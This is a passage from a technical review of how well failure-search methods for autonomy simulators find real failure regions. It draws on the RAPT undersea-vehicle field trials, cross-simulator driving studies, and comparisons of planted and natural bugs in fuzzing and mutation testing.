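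They applied the labels to 1,219 events from a traffic simulator and classified 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous events without a confirmed failure, and 690 as artifacts. Counting every event as a failure would have given about five times the number of valid failures. The number of valid failures equals the number of collisions, and the other two groups add up to the number of hard-braking events, so the artifacts were probably all hard-braking events. The result therefore does not show how often simulated collisions are spurious.

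Searching for the most dangerous events can increase the proportion of artifacts among those selected. When Cui and colleagues raised the share of artifacts and duplicates in a constructed, mixed set of events from 10 to 55 percent, the number of artifacts among the 100 events with the highest risk scores rose from 26 to 67. Their selection method chose no artifacts, but it penalizes events for being artifacts, so this mainly shows that the penalty works when the labels are right.

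The labels are less dependable for counting failure regions. In a check of 141 events, they identified artifacts perfectly, but only 41 percent of all labels agreed exactly. Most disagreements were about whether an event duplicated another, which an evaluator must know to count the regions correctly.

A simulator can also fail to produce the scenario the evaluator requested. In another test, Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from a world model, and 56 were only partly completed. In one group of runs, the driving software never responded. If these runs were recorded as passes, the reference set would omit any failures in those scenarios, so the evaluator should repeat the runs or exclude the scenarios from the score.

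## What happened when a search went from test functions to an undersea vehicle?

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed a search method on test functions with known boundaries, ran it on a vehicle simulator, then tried some of its results on a real vehicle at a naval test range. Mullins describes the project as the first to use a search-based method to design field tests.

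The product is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which the Department of Defense's Test Resource Management Center funded under a contract whose number dates from fiscal year 2014. The laboratory published the search method in 2017 and held the final demonstration that November. Mullins's dissertation followed in 2018.

The tool simulates thousands of missions to choose which tests to run in the water. It recommends pairs of scenarios that are nearly alike but turn out differently. Each pair straddles a performance boundary, which may be the limit state between passing and failing or a boundary between different kinds of success or failure.

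### A search that looks for disagreement

The 2017 version fitted a Gaussian process and favored scenarios where the predicted score was both steep and uncertain. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of them. Mullins's faster alternative looks only at each proposed scenario's nearest neighbors among the completed runs:

information = (variation in the neighbors' scores)ᵃ × (mean distance to the neighbors)ᵇ

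The constants a and b set the balance between refining known boundaries and exploring. The search starts with a random batch of runs. It then proposes many new scenarios at random, runs the batch with the highest information, and repeats until the evaluation budget is used up.

When outcomes are categories, the variation is the share of pairs of neighbors whose outcomes differ. Here is an example with five neighbors and both constants set to 1:

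| Proposed scenario | Neighbors' outcomes | Pairs that differ | Mean distance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 pass, 2 fail | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| B | 4 pass, 1 fail | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| C | 5 pass | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The search ranks B above A because it has sampled the boundary near B less densely. It ranks C last, although C lies in the most sparsely sampled part of the search space.

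C's score of zero is bad for region recall. If a small pocket of failures lies inside a large passing area, the neighbors all have the same result, so the formula doesn't direct the search there until a run hits the pocket by chance. The problem is milder with continuous scores, which are rarely identical.

### Functions made to look like a vehicle's results

Mullins and colleagues built three test functions in 2017. Custom2D has two inputs, a continuous score and 11 features, including peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. Plates2D scatters seed points over a square and gives every scenario the score of the nearest seed, so its boundaries are straight lines between flat plates. Plates3D does the same in a cube.

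The test functions resemble vehicle results mainly in how they look. Mullins plots Custom2D beside the fuel levels from a simple simulated mission, and Plates2D beside that mission's outcomes. Plates2D may be too easy as a test of recall. Its plates fill the whole space and their boundaries usually meet at corners, so a search that follows one boundary will often reach the next.

The table compares the nearest-neighbor search with an evenly spread Sobol sequence. Precision and coverage are the boundary scores defined earlier, measured after 1,000 samples for problems with two inputs and 3,000 for those with three.

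| Function | Method | Precision | Coverage | Samples for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom2D | Sobol | 6.4% | 31.8% | 800 |
| | Nearest neighbor | 19.2% | 59.2% | 700 |
| Plates2D | Sobol | 6.4% | 31.7% | 1,100 |
| | Nearest neighbor | 19.2% | 59.2% | 500 |
| Plates3D | Sobol | 3.5% | 1.3% | 26,200 |
| | Nearest neighbor | 12.2% | 4.7% | 12,100 |

The near-identical precision and coverage figures for Custom2D and Plates2D are probably due to the copying error mentioned earlier. Judging by the last column, the nearest-neighbor search needs a little under half as many samples as Sobol on both plate functions. But adding the third input raised the number of samples needed about 24-fold for both methods, which far outweighs the reduction from using the nearest-neighbor search.

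A boundary can also go undetected after the search has sampled it, because a second program has to identify it in the data. Mullins and colleagues tested two versions of that program on evenly spread samples. The version that groups runs by score identified 88 percent of the samples near a boundary on Plates2D but only 61 percent on Plates3D. The other version, which keeps the runs where the score changes most steeply, identified 33 percent on Plates2D and 89 percent on Plates3D. A team that didn't know the true boundaries would have had trouble choosing between the two versions.

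### Inputs with no effect

Mullins next added up to ten inputs with no effect to Plates3D and gave each search 10,000 samples. The plain nearest-neighbor search lost about 90 percent of its precision and soon did no better than Sobol. It weights all inputs equally when measuring distance, so with three useful inputs and ten useless ones, the useless ones contribute 77 percent of the average squared distance. Two scenarios that count as neighbors can therefore differ widely in the useful inputs.

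To correct this, Mullins fits a classification tree to the completed runs, estimates how much each input affects the outcome, and scales down the unimportant inputs before measuring distance. This scaled version lost only about 15 percent of its precision. It also did better than the unscaled version when Mullins combined four two-input functions into one problem with eight inputs and four scores, although its performance fell somewhat as the number of scores rose.

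The test doesn't cover an input that matters only in a region the search hasn't found yet. That input would look unimportant in the completed runs, and the scaling would make the search less sensitive to it. Obstacles are plausible examples, since an obstacle in a distant corner doesn't affect most missions.

### Blurred boundaries and random errors

Real missions also vary from run to run. In the study of 40,000 scenarios described earlier, errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position added noise with a bell-shaped distribution to measurements such as its closest distance to a no-go area. This noise makes the outcome uncertain near a boundary but has little effect elsewhere.

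Mullins blurred the boundaries of Plates2D to imitate uncertain outcomes. The nearest-neighbor search outperformed Sobol sampling until the blur reached a standard deviation of 0.35. At that level, outcomes were uncertain almost everywhere, and the search spread its samples as evenly as Sobol did.

Errors that could occur anywhere reduced the search's performance more. When Mullins gave every run the same chance of returning a wrong outcome, performance fell steeply as that chance rose from 0 to 10 percent, though it remained better than Sobol's. The drop follows from the formula. If five neighbors should all pass and each has a 10 percent chance of a wrong result, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one is wrong. The neighbors then disagree as they would at a real boundary, so the search places runs there.

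In 2019 Mullins and colleagues saw the blurring in the simulator as they raised the drift of the vehicle's navigation system to 1 meter per second. The boundaries between success and failure widened until nearly every scenario counted as lying on one. Boundaries based on continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, barely changed. A vehicle that narrowly misses its survey area fails the mission despite making the same decisions as one that reaches it, but a vehicle that turns back early ends up much farther away.

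The team therefore arranged the scores in a tree, with overall mission and safety success at the top and measurements like these at the bottom. To test this approach, they built another known-answer function with two inputs and 12 scores on three levels. It has four groups of outcomes at the top level and 27 at the bottom.

On this function, a search guided by the top-level scores mapped the top-level boundaries closely but put few samples on the finer boundaries inside each group. Searching on the bottom-level scores fixed this when the function had two inputs, but Mullins warns that it spreads samples too thinly when there are many inputs.

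### Eighteen parameters and no answer key

In the main simulator study, the vehicle had to visit three survey areas in a specified order, surface in a transmission area during a set time window, avoid obstacles and a no-go area, and return to a recovery point. The 18 scenario parameters defined the start time, the timing and length of the transmission window, the order of the survey areas, and the positions of the transmission area, the no-go area and five obstacles. The tidal current peaked at 3 meters per second, the same as the vehicle's top speed.

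The laboratory wrote the autonomy software and deliberately made the software's decisions suboptimal, so that failures would be common enough to study. Mullins classified each mission by whether it met its objectives and whether it obeyed the safety rules, which gives four outcomes and six possible types of boundary between them. Mature software would probably fail less often and in smaller regions, so the study provides little evidence of how well the search finds rare failures.

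Mullins submitted a million runs each for the Sobol sequence and the scaled nearest-neighbor search. About 850,000 of the Sobol runs and 883,000 of the search runs were valid. The rest were invalid for reasons such as an obstacle placed on top of the recovery point. Even 850,000 runs are sparse in 18 dimensions, where a grid with only three values of each parameter would need 387 million runs.

Mullins used three measures in place of coverage and precision, which need known boundaries. The first was the mix of outcomes. The adaptive search produced fewer runs with the most common outcome and more with the rare ones. But thousands of missions with the same rare outcome could all come from one failure region, so a better mix doesn't imply higher recall.

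The second measure was the mix of boundary types. The share of boundary samples on the most common type fell by 20 percent, while the shares of the other five rose by at least 50 percent. Sobol had evidently found all six types too, since those five shares must have started above zero to rise by a percentage. Each type may include many separate boundaries, so we can't tell from the number of types how many boundaries either search missed.

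The third was the distance between the two scenarios in each boundary pair, which averaged about 10 percent less for the adaptive search. A shorter distance helps an engineer work out what caused the change in behavior. By Mullins's conversion, a distance of 0.01 can mean a 27-minute change in start time or a 457-meter change in an obstacle's position. (The conversion probably includes the scaling by importance, because 1 percent of the 12-hour range of start times is only seven minutes.) Closer pairs show that the search mapped the boundaries it found in finer detail, but it could do this and still miss a failure region entirely.

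Mullins could have estimated relative recall by pooling the 1.7 million runs, grouping the failures and counting how many groups each search had reached.

### What 2,000 extra runs revealed

For the field trials, the team reduced the mission to 13 parameters. They removed three small obstacles that rarely changed the vehicle's behavior, added the starting battery level, and shrank the area so that each mission took less than 30 minutes. Removing the obstacles made the search more efficient, but it also meant the search could not find any rare failure that depended on them.

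The team made the remaining obstacles virtual because it had no practical way to place large barriers in the water and the vehicle had no sonar to detect them. The software treated no-go areas as obstacles detected by a simulated sonar, so the trials could test the vehicle's decisions and navigation but not its ability to sense an obstacle.

The team generated 150,000 scenarios, a fifth of them by a broad search and the rest adaptively, and about 123,000 ran successfully. The vehicle met its mission objectives in 93 percent but broke a safety rule in 57 percent. From these, the team chose five boundary pairs, or ten scenarios, to test in the water. They favored behavior that was relevant and easy to reproduce, and left out boundaries caused by intermittent software faults.

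The team suspected that the search had sampled the finer boundaries too sparsely because it had concentrated on the top-level scores. They ran another 2,000 slight variations of each of the ten chosen scenarios. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the main search had indicated, with estimated distances of 0.04 to 0.10 instead of 0.25 to 0.34. These figures are approximate, because the published table lists the same scenario numbers for two pairs and repeats several distances.

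The extra runs also revealed boundaries that the main search had missed near three of the five pairs. Near the second pair, the battery level determined whether the vehicle would resume its survey after transmitting. The main search had already found this kind of decision in the fourth pair but had not shown that it also occurred near the second. Near the third pair, a very small change in the transmission window changed the number of survey areas the vehicle completed from one to as many as three.

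This follow-up is the closest the project came to measuring recall on the vehicle. The extra runs served as a small reference set, and the main search had missed at least one boundary in three of the five places checked. That proportion can't be applied to the whole search space, because the team picked places beside known boundaries and chose some of those places for their sensitivity. The follow-up also could not reveal a failure region far from all ten scenarios.

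On the simulator, the search missed the kind of boundaries that tests on the 12-score function had suggested it would miss. In this respect the benchmark predicted the search's behavior well, and it gave the team a reason to look for the gaps before putting the vehicle in the water.

### Five boundary pairs in the water

The trials took place from November 14 to 17, 2017, at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington. The vehicle was an Iver2, about 1.5 meters long and 27 kilograms in weight. The team had time for 24 runs and planned to run each of the ten scenarios twice, keeping the other four runs in reserve.

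The simulator's predictions soon failed to match what happened in the water. The tidal data supplied to the team had almost no relation to the currents the vehicle met. The simulator also got the vehicle's speed wrong, although Mullins describes the real vehicle as faster in one passage and slower in others. Overall, Mullins reports, the vehicle behaved as if its time windows were later and its battery fuller than planned.

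Mullins compares the effect to shifting every boundary in the search space in the same direction. If the shift is larger than the gap between two scenarios, both can end up on the same side of the boundary and produce the same behavior. This happened to two of the five pairs:

| Pair | Predicted change in behavior | Result in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vehicle enters a no-go area close to a waypoint in one scenario but not in the other | Matched the simulation |
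| 2 | The vehicle abandons a waypoint if a no-go area is too close to it | The change appeared, but the rest of the route differed because the vehicle had more battery left |
| 3 | A shorter transmission window makes the vehicle leave its survey early | Both scenarios fell on the same side; the change appeared after the team altered the window lengths |
| 4 | With enough battery, the vehicle resumes its survey after transmitting | Both scenarios fell on the same side; the change appeared after the team lowered one starting battery level, but the vehicle returned earlier than predicted |
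| 5 | The vehicle transmits before finishing its survey, which leads to success in one scenario and failure in the other | Matched the simulation in the only run of the pair before the weather became unsafe |

Mullins counts all five pairs as successes because every targeted change eventually appeared. Only three changes appeared without adjustment, and only two pairs matched the simulation throughout. The two adjusted pairs show that the boundaries exist near the predicted places, but they are weaker evidence that the simulator located them accurately. The 2,000-run follow-up had indicated that both pairs were sensitive, and the team had designed modified scenarios in advance.

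Five pairs are too few to estimate a success rate. If three of five randomly chosen pairs work without adjustment, the true rate could be as low as 19 percent (a one-sided 95 percent limit). The team chose behavior that was easy to reproduce rather than choosing pairs at random, so the rate for all the boundaries in the simulator may well be lower.

### What the trials could not reveal

Every run in the water tested a place where the simulator had predicted a boundary. Such trials can expose a false prediction, but they are a poor way to find a failure that the search or the simulator missed. For example, a failure that depended on Keyport's real currents might not exist in the simulator.

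To look for missed failures, the team would have needed to run scenarios that the simulator marked as safe. Even if all 24 runs had used random scenarios of this kind and every one had passed, up to 12 percent of such scenarios could still fail, at the same level of confidence.

The trials also could not show that the adaptive search was better than Sobol, because the team tested no boundary pairs from a Sobol data set in the water. The evidence for the adaptive search's advantage comes only from the test functions and from the three substitute measures in the simulator.

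The laboratory also changed its method along the way, moving from a Gaussian process to nearest neighbors and then to scaled inputs, and it changed the mission between the large simulator study and the trials. These were sensible improvements, some of them prompted by the benchmarks, but they mean that none of the test-function scores came from the exact system that went to Keyport.

I would put more weight on the weaknesses that the test functions exposed than on the scores.

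### Later work with the tool

Mullins reported in 2018 that the software was in place at Keyport, where engineers would use it to design more tests of undersea vehicles. The trade publication UST Media cites it as an example of a safety-testing tool already in use.

A member of the original team later extended the search. Stankiewicz (2022), in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, replaced the nearest-neighbor estimate with a random forest, a surrogate model that averages many decision trees. The new search ranks scenarios by a weighted sum:

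information = distance to neighbors + 5 × (1 − predicted score) + 4 × (width of the prediction interval)

Scores run from 0 to 1, and low scores indicate failure. Because the formula adds its terms instead of multiplying them, an unexplored scenario whose neighbors all pass still has a value above zero, unlike in the earlier example. However, distance has the smallest weight of the three terms.

Stankiewicz used the search on a 29-foot autonomous boat that must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. The search generated 3,000 scenarios with three parameters, 7,000 with five and 14,000 with seven. Experts and former ship captains had written 64 scenarios by hand, which covered only a small part of the three-parameter search space.

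Before testing the undersea vehicle, Stankiewicz again used functions with known answers, this time generated at random. Each had several plateaus with random scores and locations, smoothed edges and a little noise. Stankiewicz measured how accurately surrogate models predicted the change in score between two such functions, which stood in for two versions of the software. The study did not score how failures were grouped, because Stankiewicz considered the true groups too subjective. But the location of every plateau was known, so region recall could have been measured if a failure region had been defined in advance.

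## Does recall on planted failures predict recall on real ones?

No published study appears to have measured the recall of the same search methods on both benchmarks with known failure regions and an autonomy simulator. The undersea project used both kinds of problem but had no reference list of the vehicle's failure regions. The nearest evidence comes from engineers who ran the same scenarios in two simulators and from software testing researchers who compared inserted faults with natural ones. This evidence suggests that recall figures rarely carry over from one setting to another, but it doesn't settle whether the rankings of search methods do.

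### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People who say that a benchmark predicts performance may mean that ranking methods by the number of regions they find gives the same order on the benchmark and the simulator. Testing this requires running several methods on both. As with pooled failures, the methods can be ranked without knowing exactly how many regions the simulator has.

People who say that recall on planted failures predicts recall on real ones may mean that the figure itself carries over, so that a method that finds 90 percent of the failure regions in the benchmark finds about 90 percent of those in the simulator. Testing this claim requires a reference set dense enough to count the simulator's failure regions. The benchmark and simulator tests must also use the same evaluation budget and the same rule for what counts as a hit.

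People may expect a method that misses failure regions on an easy benchmark to miss them on a harder simulator too. To check, someone has to take methods that did badly on the benchmark and run them on a simulator. Developers usually drop a method once it fails on test functions, so there is little evidence.

One claim can hold without the others. If a simulator halves every method's recall, the ranking survives and the figure does not.

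A benchmark doesn't have to resemble the simulator closely to be useful. *Continuous Optimization Benchmarks by Simulation* (2020), which studies test functions modeled on real problems, gives a simple example. Suppose the true function is x², for x between 0 and 1, and we imitate it with either its mirror image, (x − 1)², or a constant, 0.5. The constant is closer to x² on average, with a mean squared error of 0.12 against 0.33. But most optimizers would take about as long to find the minimum of the mirror image as the minimum of x², while the constant has no single minimum. The paper therefore compares how quickly algorithms improve on each function instead of the functions' values. By the same reasoning, a benchmark could have its failures in quite different places from the simulator's and still rank the search methods correctly.

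### What changes between a benchmark and a simulator

| Difference | On a typical simulator | Likely effect on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Influential inputs | More of them | Lower |
| Jumps in the score | A scenario can go from a comfortable pass to a failure in one small step | Lower for methods that follow the score or fit a smooth surrogate; none for random sampling |
| Noise | The same scenario may pass once and fail the next time | Lower if a hit needs repeated failures; falsely higher if one failure is enough |
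| Invalid runs | Some runs return no usable score | Lower |
| Region sizes | Large in immature software, small in mature software | Either way |

The number of influential inputs matters because each added one shrinks the failure region's share of the search space. A region that spans 30 percent of the range of each influential input fills 9 percent of the space with two inputs, 0.24 percent with five and 0.0006 percent with ten. An input with no effect doesn't shrink the region, but it can still hinder a search that measures distance, as Mullins found.

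Jumps in the score are more likely to change the ranking of methods. A difference that hurts every method about equally lowers recall without changing the ranking. Jumps hurt only the methods that rely on a smooth score, so a method that comes first on a smooth benchmark could fall behind random sampling on a simulator whose score jumps.

Noise is common in driving simulators. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites work by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in the simulator CARLA were potentially inconsistent. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), many of the failures found in the driving software Apollo could not be fully reproduced, and the simulations slowed down as the tests went on. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars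 Software* (2022) reports less noise, with 1 to 5 percent of tests giving inconsistent results. The researchers discarded those tests, so their data set is less noisy than the simulator.

When scenarios fail in only some runs, recall depends on the rule for counting a hit. Suppose each scenario in a region fails in 60 percent of runs. If the evaluator counts the region as found only when a scenario fails in all three runs, a scenario from that region has a 22 percent chance of qualifying. Repeating runs to check whether a scenario qualifies also uses up the budget.

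Invalid runs tend to cluster, so a search may lose runs where failures are likely. In the undersea vehicle's scenarios, an obstacle close to the recovery point is a likely cause of a collision, but an obstacle on top of that point makes the scenario invalid. Invalid runs would do little harm if they were scattered at random. About 15 percent of the vehicle's Sobol runs were invalid, and losing that share of 1,000 random draws on the default four-branch function would reduce average recall from 66 to 60 percent.

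Failures can be easier to find in a simulator than on a benchmark because the failure regions are larger. Fewer than one in 200 scenarios fail on the default four-branch function, but the undersea vehicle broke a safety rule in more than half of the missions simulated for the field trials. Simulator failures can also be much rarer than that benchmark's. In one of the intersection scenarios that Wang and colleagues studied, about 1.5 in a million runs ended in a collision.

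### The same scenarios in two simulators

If a real failure is one that would occur on the road, a simulator is only a stand-in for real driving. Several teams have checked whether failures in one simulator recur in another.

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Both simulators ran the same software in an almost bare scene, where a car drives down a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five parameters set the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. The team ran the genetic algorithm NSGA-II 40 times in each simulator, collected 400 scenarios from each, then ran every scenario in the other simulator. They counted a violation when the system failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them.

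Of the 229 violations PreScan produced, 78 (34 percent) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 (90 percent) recurred in PreScan. Most of PreScan's violations happened at high car speeds, while Pro-SiVIC's depended mainly on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The one pattern the simulators shared was that every scenario above 72 kilometers per hour was a violation.

The broader conclusion about the search did carry over. NSGA-II found many violations in both simulators, and the quality of its results did not differ significantly between them. This mildly supports using one problem to judge a method for another, but Borg and colleagues ran only one search algorithm, so they could not test whether both simulators would rank algorithms the same way.

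*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) used three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car) and three lane-keeping systems. Its method runs two simulators together and searches for roads on which the car leaves its lane in both. The researchers then ran a sample of those roads five times in the third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time.

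For two of the lane-keeping systems, 98 to 99 percent of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey Car were also failures in the third simulator. For the remaining system, the figure was only 25 percent with that pair and 80 percent with BeamNG and Udacity. The best pair of simulators for one system was the worst for another. These rankings are of simulator pairs, but they show that an order established on one system can change on the next.

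Searches in a single simulator did worse on that last system, where fewer than a quarter of the failures they found recurred in both of the other simulators. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because a failure found by searching two simulators had to recur in only one more.

### Cheap and detailed simulators

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simplified simulators with slower, detailed ones. The simplified simulators skip the sensors and give the driving software the true positions of other road users. The team's tool, also called SimFusion, first uses paired runs to learn where the two kinds of simulator tend to agree. During a search, it sends a scenario to the fast simulator if it predicts agreement and to the detailed one otherwise.

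On 592 paired scenarios, a simpler simulator and a detailed one agreed on the outcome 78.5 percent of the time for one driving system and 62.3 percent for the other. Most of these agreements were scenarios that passed in both. The simpler simulator reproduced at most 11 percent of the detailed simulator's failures for one system and 25 percent for the other. The paper's rates are inconsistent unless the labels of the two systems were swapped, so it is unclear which system is which. In the worse case, a scenario that failed in the simpler simulator was less than half as likely as an average one to fail in the detailed simulator. These rates are rough because only about ten scenarios failed in both.

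The team then compared four searches with equal time budgets and confirmed the failures in the detailed simulator. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search and the failure coverage:

| Driving scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17; 23% | 76; 60% | 164; 11% | 247; 94% |
| Cut-in | 0; 0% | 129; 83% | 88; 17% | 177; 100% |
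| Highway lane change | 6; 22% | 16; 77% | 37; 55% | 44; 88% |

The coverage figures count only failures that the four searches found, so they don't measure recall over all failure regions. Sorokin and colleagues described each failure by features such as speed and closest distance, clustered the failures, and calculated the share of clusters that each search reached. SimFusion's 100 percent on the cut-in scenario therefore means that it reached every cluster that any of the four searches reached. The pool is also biased toward SimFusion, which contributed about half of its failures.

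The pool was missing some failures. The team reran a sample of the scenarios that SimFusion had run only in the less detailed simulator, where they had passed. In the detailed simulator, 20 percent of the sample failed in the braking case and 16 percent in the highway case. SimFusion's true recall may therefore be lower than its coverage.

The table also shows that a ranking depends on the score. In the braking and highway cases, the surrogate-assisted search found more than twice as many failures as the search using only the detailed simulator, yet its coverage was lower in all three cases. Any claim that a ranking carries over therefore has to specify the score.

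### When the stand-in is a weak guide

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, studied how much a stand-in can help a search for failures of the real target. In each of their four tasks, the search can run the stand-in often but the target only a limited number of times. One task pairs a walking robot with a simulation of it, and another tests a vehicle detector on real street images and on synthetic copies of them.

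The method predicts the target's score from a surrogate fitted to the target runs, then corrects the prediction with results from the stand-in. The weight of the correction depends on how strongly the stand-in's scores correlate with the target's. In a motion-planning task, where replayed traffic stood in for traffic that reacts to the vehicle, the average correlation in the failure regions was only about 0.15, so the weight fell almost to zero and the stand-in hardly helped. On the street images, the correlation was about 0.5, and 24 percent of the selected tests failed, compared with 14 percent for a version that took the same number of samples from the surrogate alone.

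A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in the scores, and 0.15 for about 2 percent. The value of a stand-in evidently varies widely between tasks, so a team has to measure it on the target.

The study measures diversity rather than region recall. Its diversity score is the average distance between the failures found, so a search that found two failures in opposite corners could outscore one that found every region in between. On the street images, the version built only to explore had the highest diversity and found the fewest failures at the lower severity threshold. The version without either diversity-promoting feature found the most failures and had the lowest diversity.

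All of these studies test whether individual failures carry over between systems, which matters to a team that wants to fix them. Whether a search method's recall carries over is a separate question, because two problems can have failures in different places and still be equally hard for every method, as the mirror-image function shows.

### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

Software testers have compared planted and natural failures more directly. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to find one that makes it crash. To score fuzzers, researchers insert bugs into real programs. LAVA, a widely used tool for this, follows a sample input through the program and plants memory errors along its path. In the simplest version, each error occurs when four bytes of the input match a particular value.

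*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with inserted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Sixteen of the programs came from a bug-finding competition and contained 978 inserted bugs. The fuzzers found 828 of these, or 85 percent. Without one program, whose 97 bugs were of a kind that may be impossible to trigger, the figure is 94 percent. The same programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, none of which the fuzzers found.

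The zero exaggerates the gap. Seventeen of the natural bugs needed command-line options that the experiments didn't use, so no fuzzer could have found them. Most of the natural bugs were also visible only with a memory checker, and the experiments ran without one. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four natural bugs in one of the programs.

The location of the bugs is firmer evidence. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 inserted bugs lay at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. This follows from LAVA's design, because it can only plant bugs along a path that some known input already takes. Natural bugs have no such limit. In the SQL database, a third of the code that runs when the known natural bugs are triggered was not reached by any fuzzer in any experiment.

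None of the eight fuzzers in the study found any of the natural bugs, so it can't show whether their ranking on planted bugs carries over to real ones. But it casts doubt on the argument that a fuzzer that misses planted bugs will also miss real ones. Without help, the popular fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs in a day. Given a list of constants extracted from the program, it found 655, because many of the planted bugs are triggered only when the input contains one of those constants. AFL has found many real bugs without such a list, so its poor score reflected a peculiarity of the benchmark.

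Another benchmark, Magma, takes real bugs that programmers have already fixed and puts them back into current versions of the software. Each bug has an added check that records whether an input reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the bug by meeting the conditions for the fault. The first release, described in *Magma* (2020), had 118 bugs. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer version with 127. In 24-hour runs, three fuzzers triggered 40, 28 and 10 of them, for recalls of 31, 22 and 8 percent. Together they reached 77 bugs and triggered 43.

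A pooled recall of 34 percent is far below the 85 percent for inserted bugs, but the figures are only loosely comparable because Bundt and colleagues used more fuzzers and ran some of them for weeks. Magma probably overstates recall on natural bugs, because it contains only bugs that people had already found.

### A method that shone on simulated failures

Adaptive random testing spreads its tests evenly over the input space. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) introduced the method after other researchers had found that how well some test strategies work depends on the geometric pattern of the failing inputs. If failures form compact groups, a test close to one that passed will probably pass too, so spreading the tests should reveal a failure sooner. Many later papers called the method effective because it needed fewer tests than random sampling to find the first failure.

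Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that all of this evidence came from simulated failures or from programs that failed unreasonably often. They tried the method on 3,727 mutants, which are copies of real programs with small, automatically inserted errors, and ran nearly ten trillion tests. Given a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure, and it took far longer to find one. On a simple program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures in milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long.

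The time goes into calculating distances. The usual version of the method draws ten candidates for each new test and compares each with every earlier test. A sequence of n tests therefore requires about 5n² distance calculations, which is five million for 1,000 tests and five trillion for a million.

This objection hardly applies to autonomy simulators. At ten seconds a run, 10,000 runs take 28 hours, and the 500 million distance calculations would add only minutes. The other result is more relevant because the advantage per test was also small. A method can lose its advantage either because the real failures are different or because the benchmark ignores overhead that matters in practice.

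Meyer, a co-author of one of the criticized papers, replied in *Testing insights* (2011). Meyer agreed that the number of tests before the first failure is a poor criterion, and pointed out that the paper had itself reported that its method took 1.6 times as long as random testing. Arcuri and Briand had criticized one kind of artificial failure using evidence from mutants, which are another kind. Meyer rejected that evidence because nobody had shown that inserted errors resemble the logical mistakes programmers make.

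Just and colleagues (2014) compared mutants, which are small planted faults, with 357 real faults from five Java programs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* Test suites that detected more mutants were also better at detecting the real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests covered. For 73 percent of the real faults, the test that exposed the fault also exposed a mutant that the other tests had missed. Mutants are therefore a reasonable substitute for most real faults, but more than a quarter of the real faults had no such mutant.

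A later study, *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis and colleagues, 2018), found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection once the test suites had the same number of tests. Larger suites detect more mutants and more real faults, so the two figures rise together. Among suites of equal size, those with the best mutation scores still detected significantly more real faults than randomly chosen ones. In a comparison of failure searches, the evaluation budget corresponds to suite size, so recall on planted failures could correlate strongly with recall on real ones across different budgets even if the benchmark doesn't show which method is better.

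### How far the analogy holds

Planted failures may be more realistic in autonomy simulators than in software. When an inserted software bug triggers on only one value in four billion, a fuzzer gets no signal that it is close unless it can split the comparison into parts. Scenario parameters in a simulator are mostly continuous, and the neighbors of a failing scenario usually fail too. A disc or a half-plane is a crude model of such a failure region, but it is less artificial than a single trigger value.

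Natural failures may also be easier to find in new autonomy software than in old programs. People have fuzzed some of the programs in Bundt and colleagues' study for years and fixed the bugs that fuzzers find easily, so the remaining bugs tend to be hard for fuzzers to find. New autonomy software hasn't been through this process, so a search may do better on it than on a demanding benchmark. This advantage should shrink as the team fixes the failures its search finds.

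The bias in placement does carry over to test functions. LAVA plants bugs in code that a known input already reaches, and the designer of a test function plants failures inside a box that the search will sample, usually with a score that slopes toward them. A real vehicle can fail outside that box or where no slope leads to the failure. A failure that depends on a rare combination of tide, battery level and obstacle position is more like the natural bugs that the fuzzers never reached.

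The software evidence is therefore strong enough to reject the claim that recall on planted failures generally matches recall on real ones. The evidence on rankings is mixed. Adaptive random testing lost its lead on more realistic programs, but test suites with good mutant scores were in fact better. A method's failure on a benchmark seems to carry over to a simulator only if its cause is also present there. AFL failed because the planted bugs had magic numbers, which most real bugs don't have. Mullins's search concentrated on the top-level scores and so neglected fine boundaries, both on the benchmark and on the vehicle simulator.

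### A study that would settle the matter

The study should start with several vehicle simulators that have three to five scenario parameters and take about ten seconds a run. For each, the organizers would build a reference set of 100,000 random runs, which would take 12 days on one machine or 14 hours on 20. Any failure region that a random run has at least a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting would have at least a 95 percent chance of appearing in the reference set.

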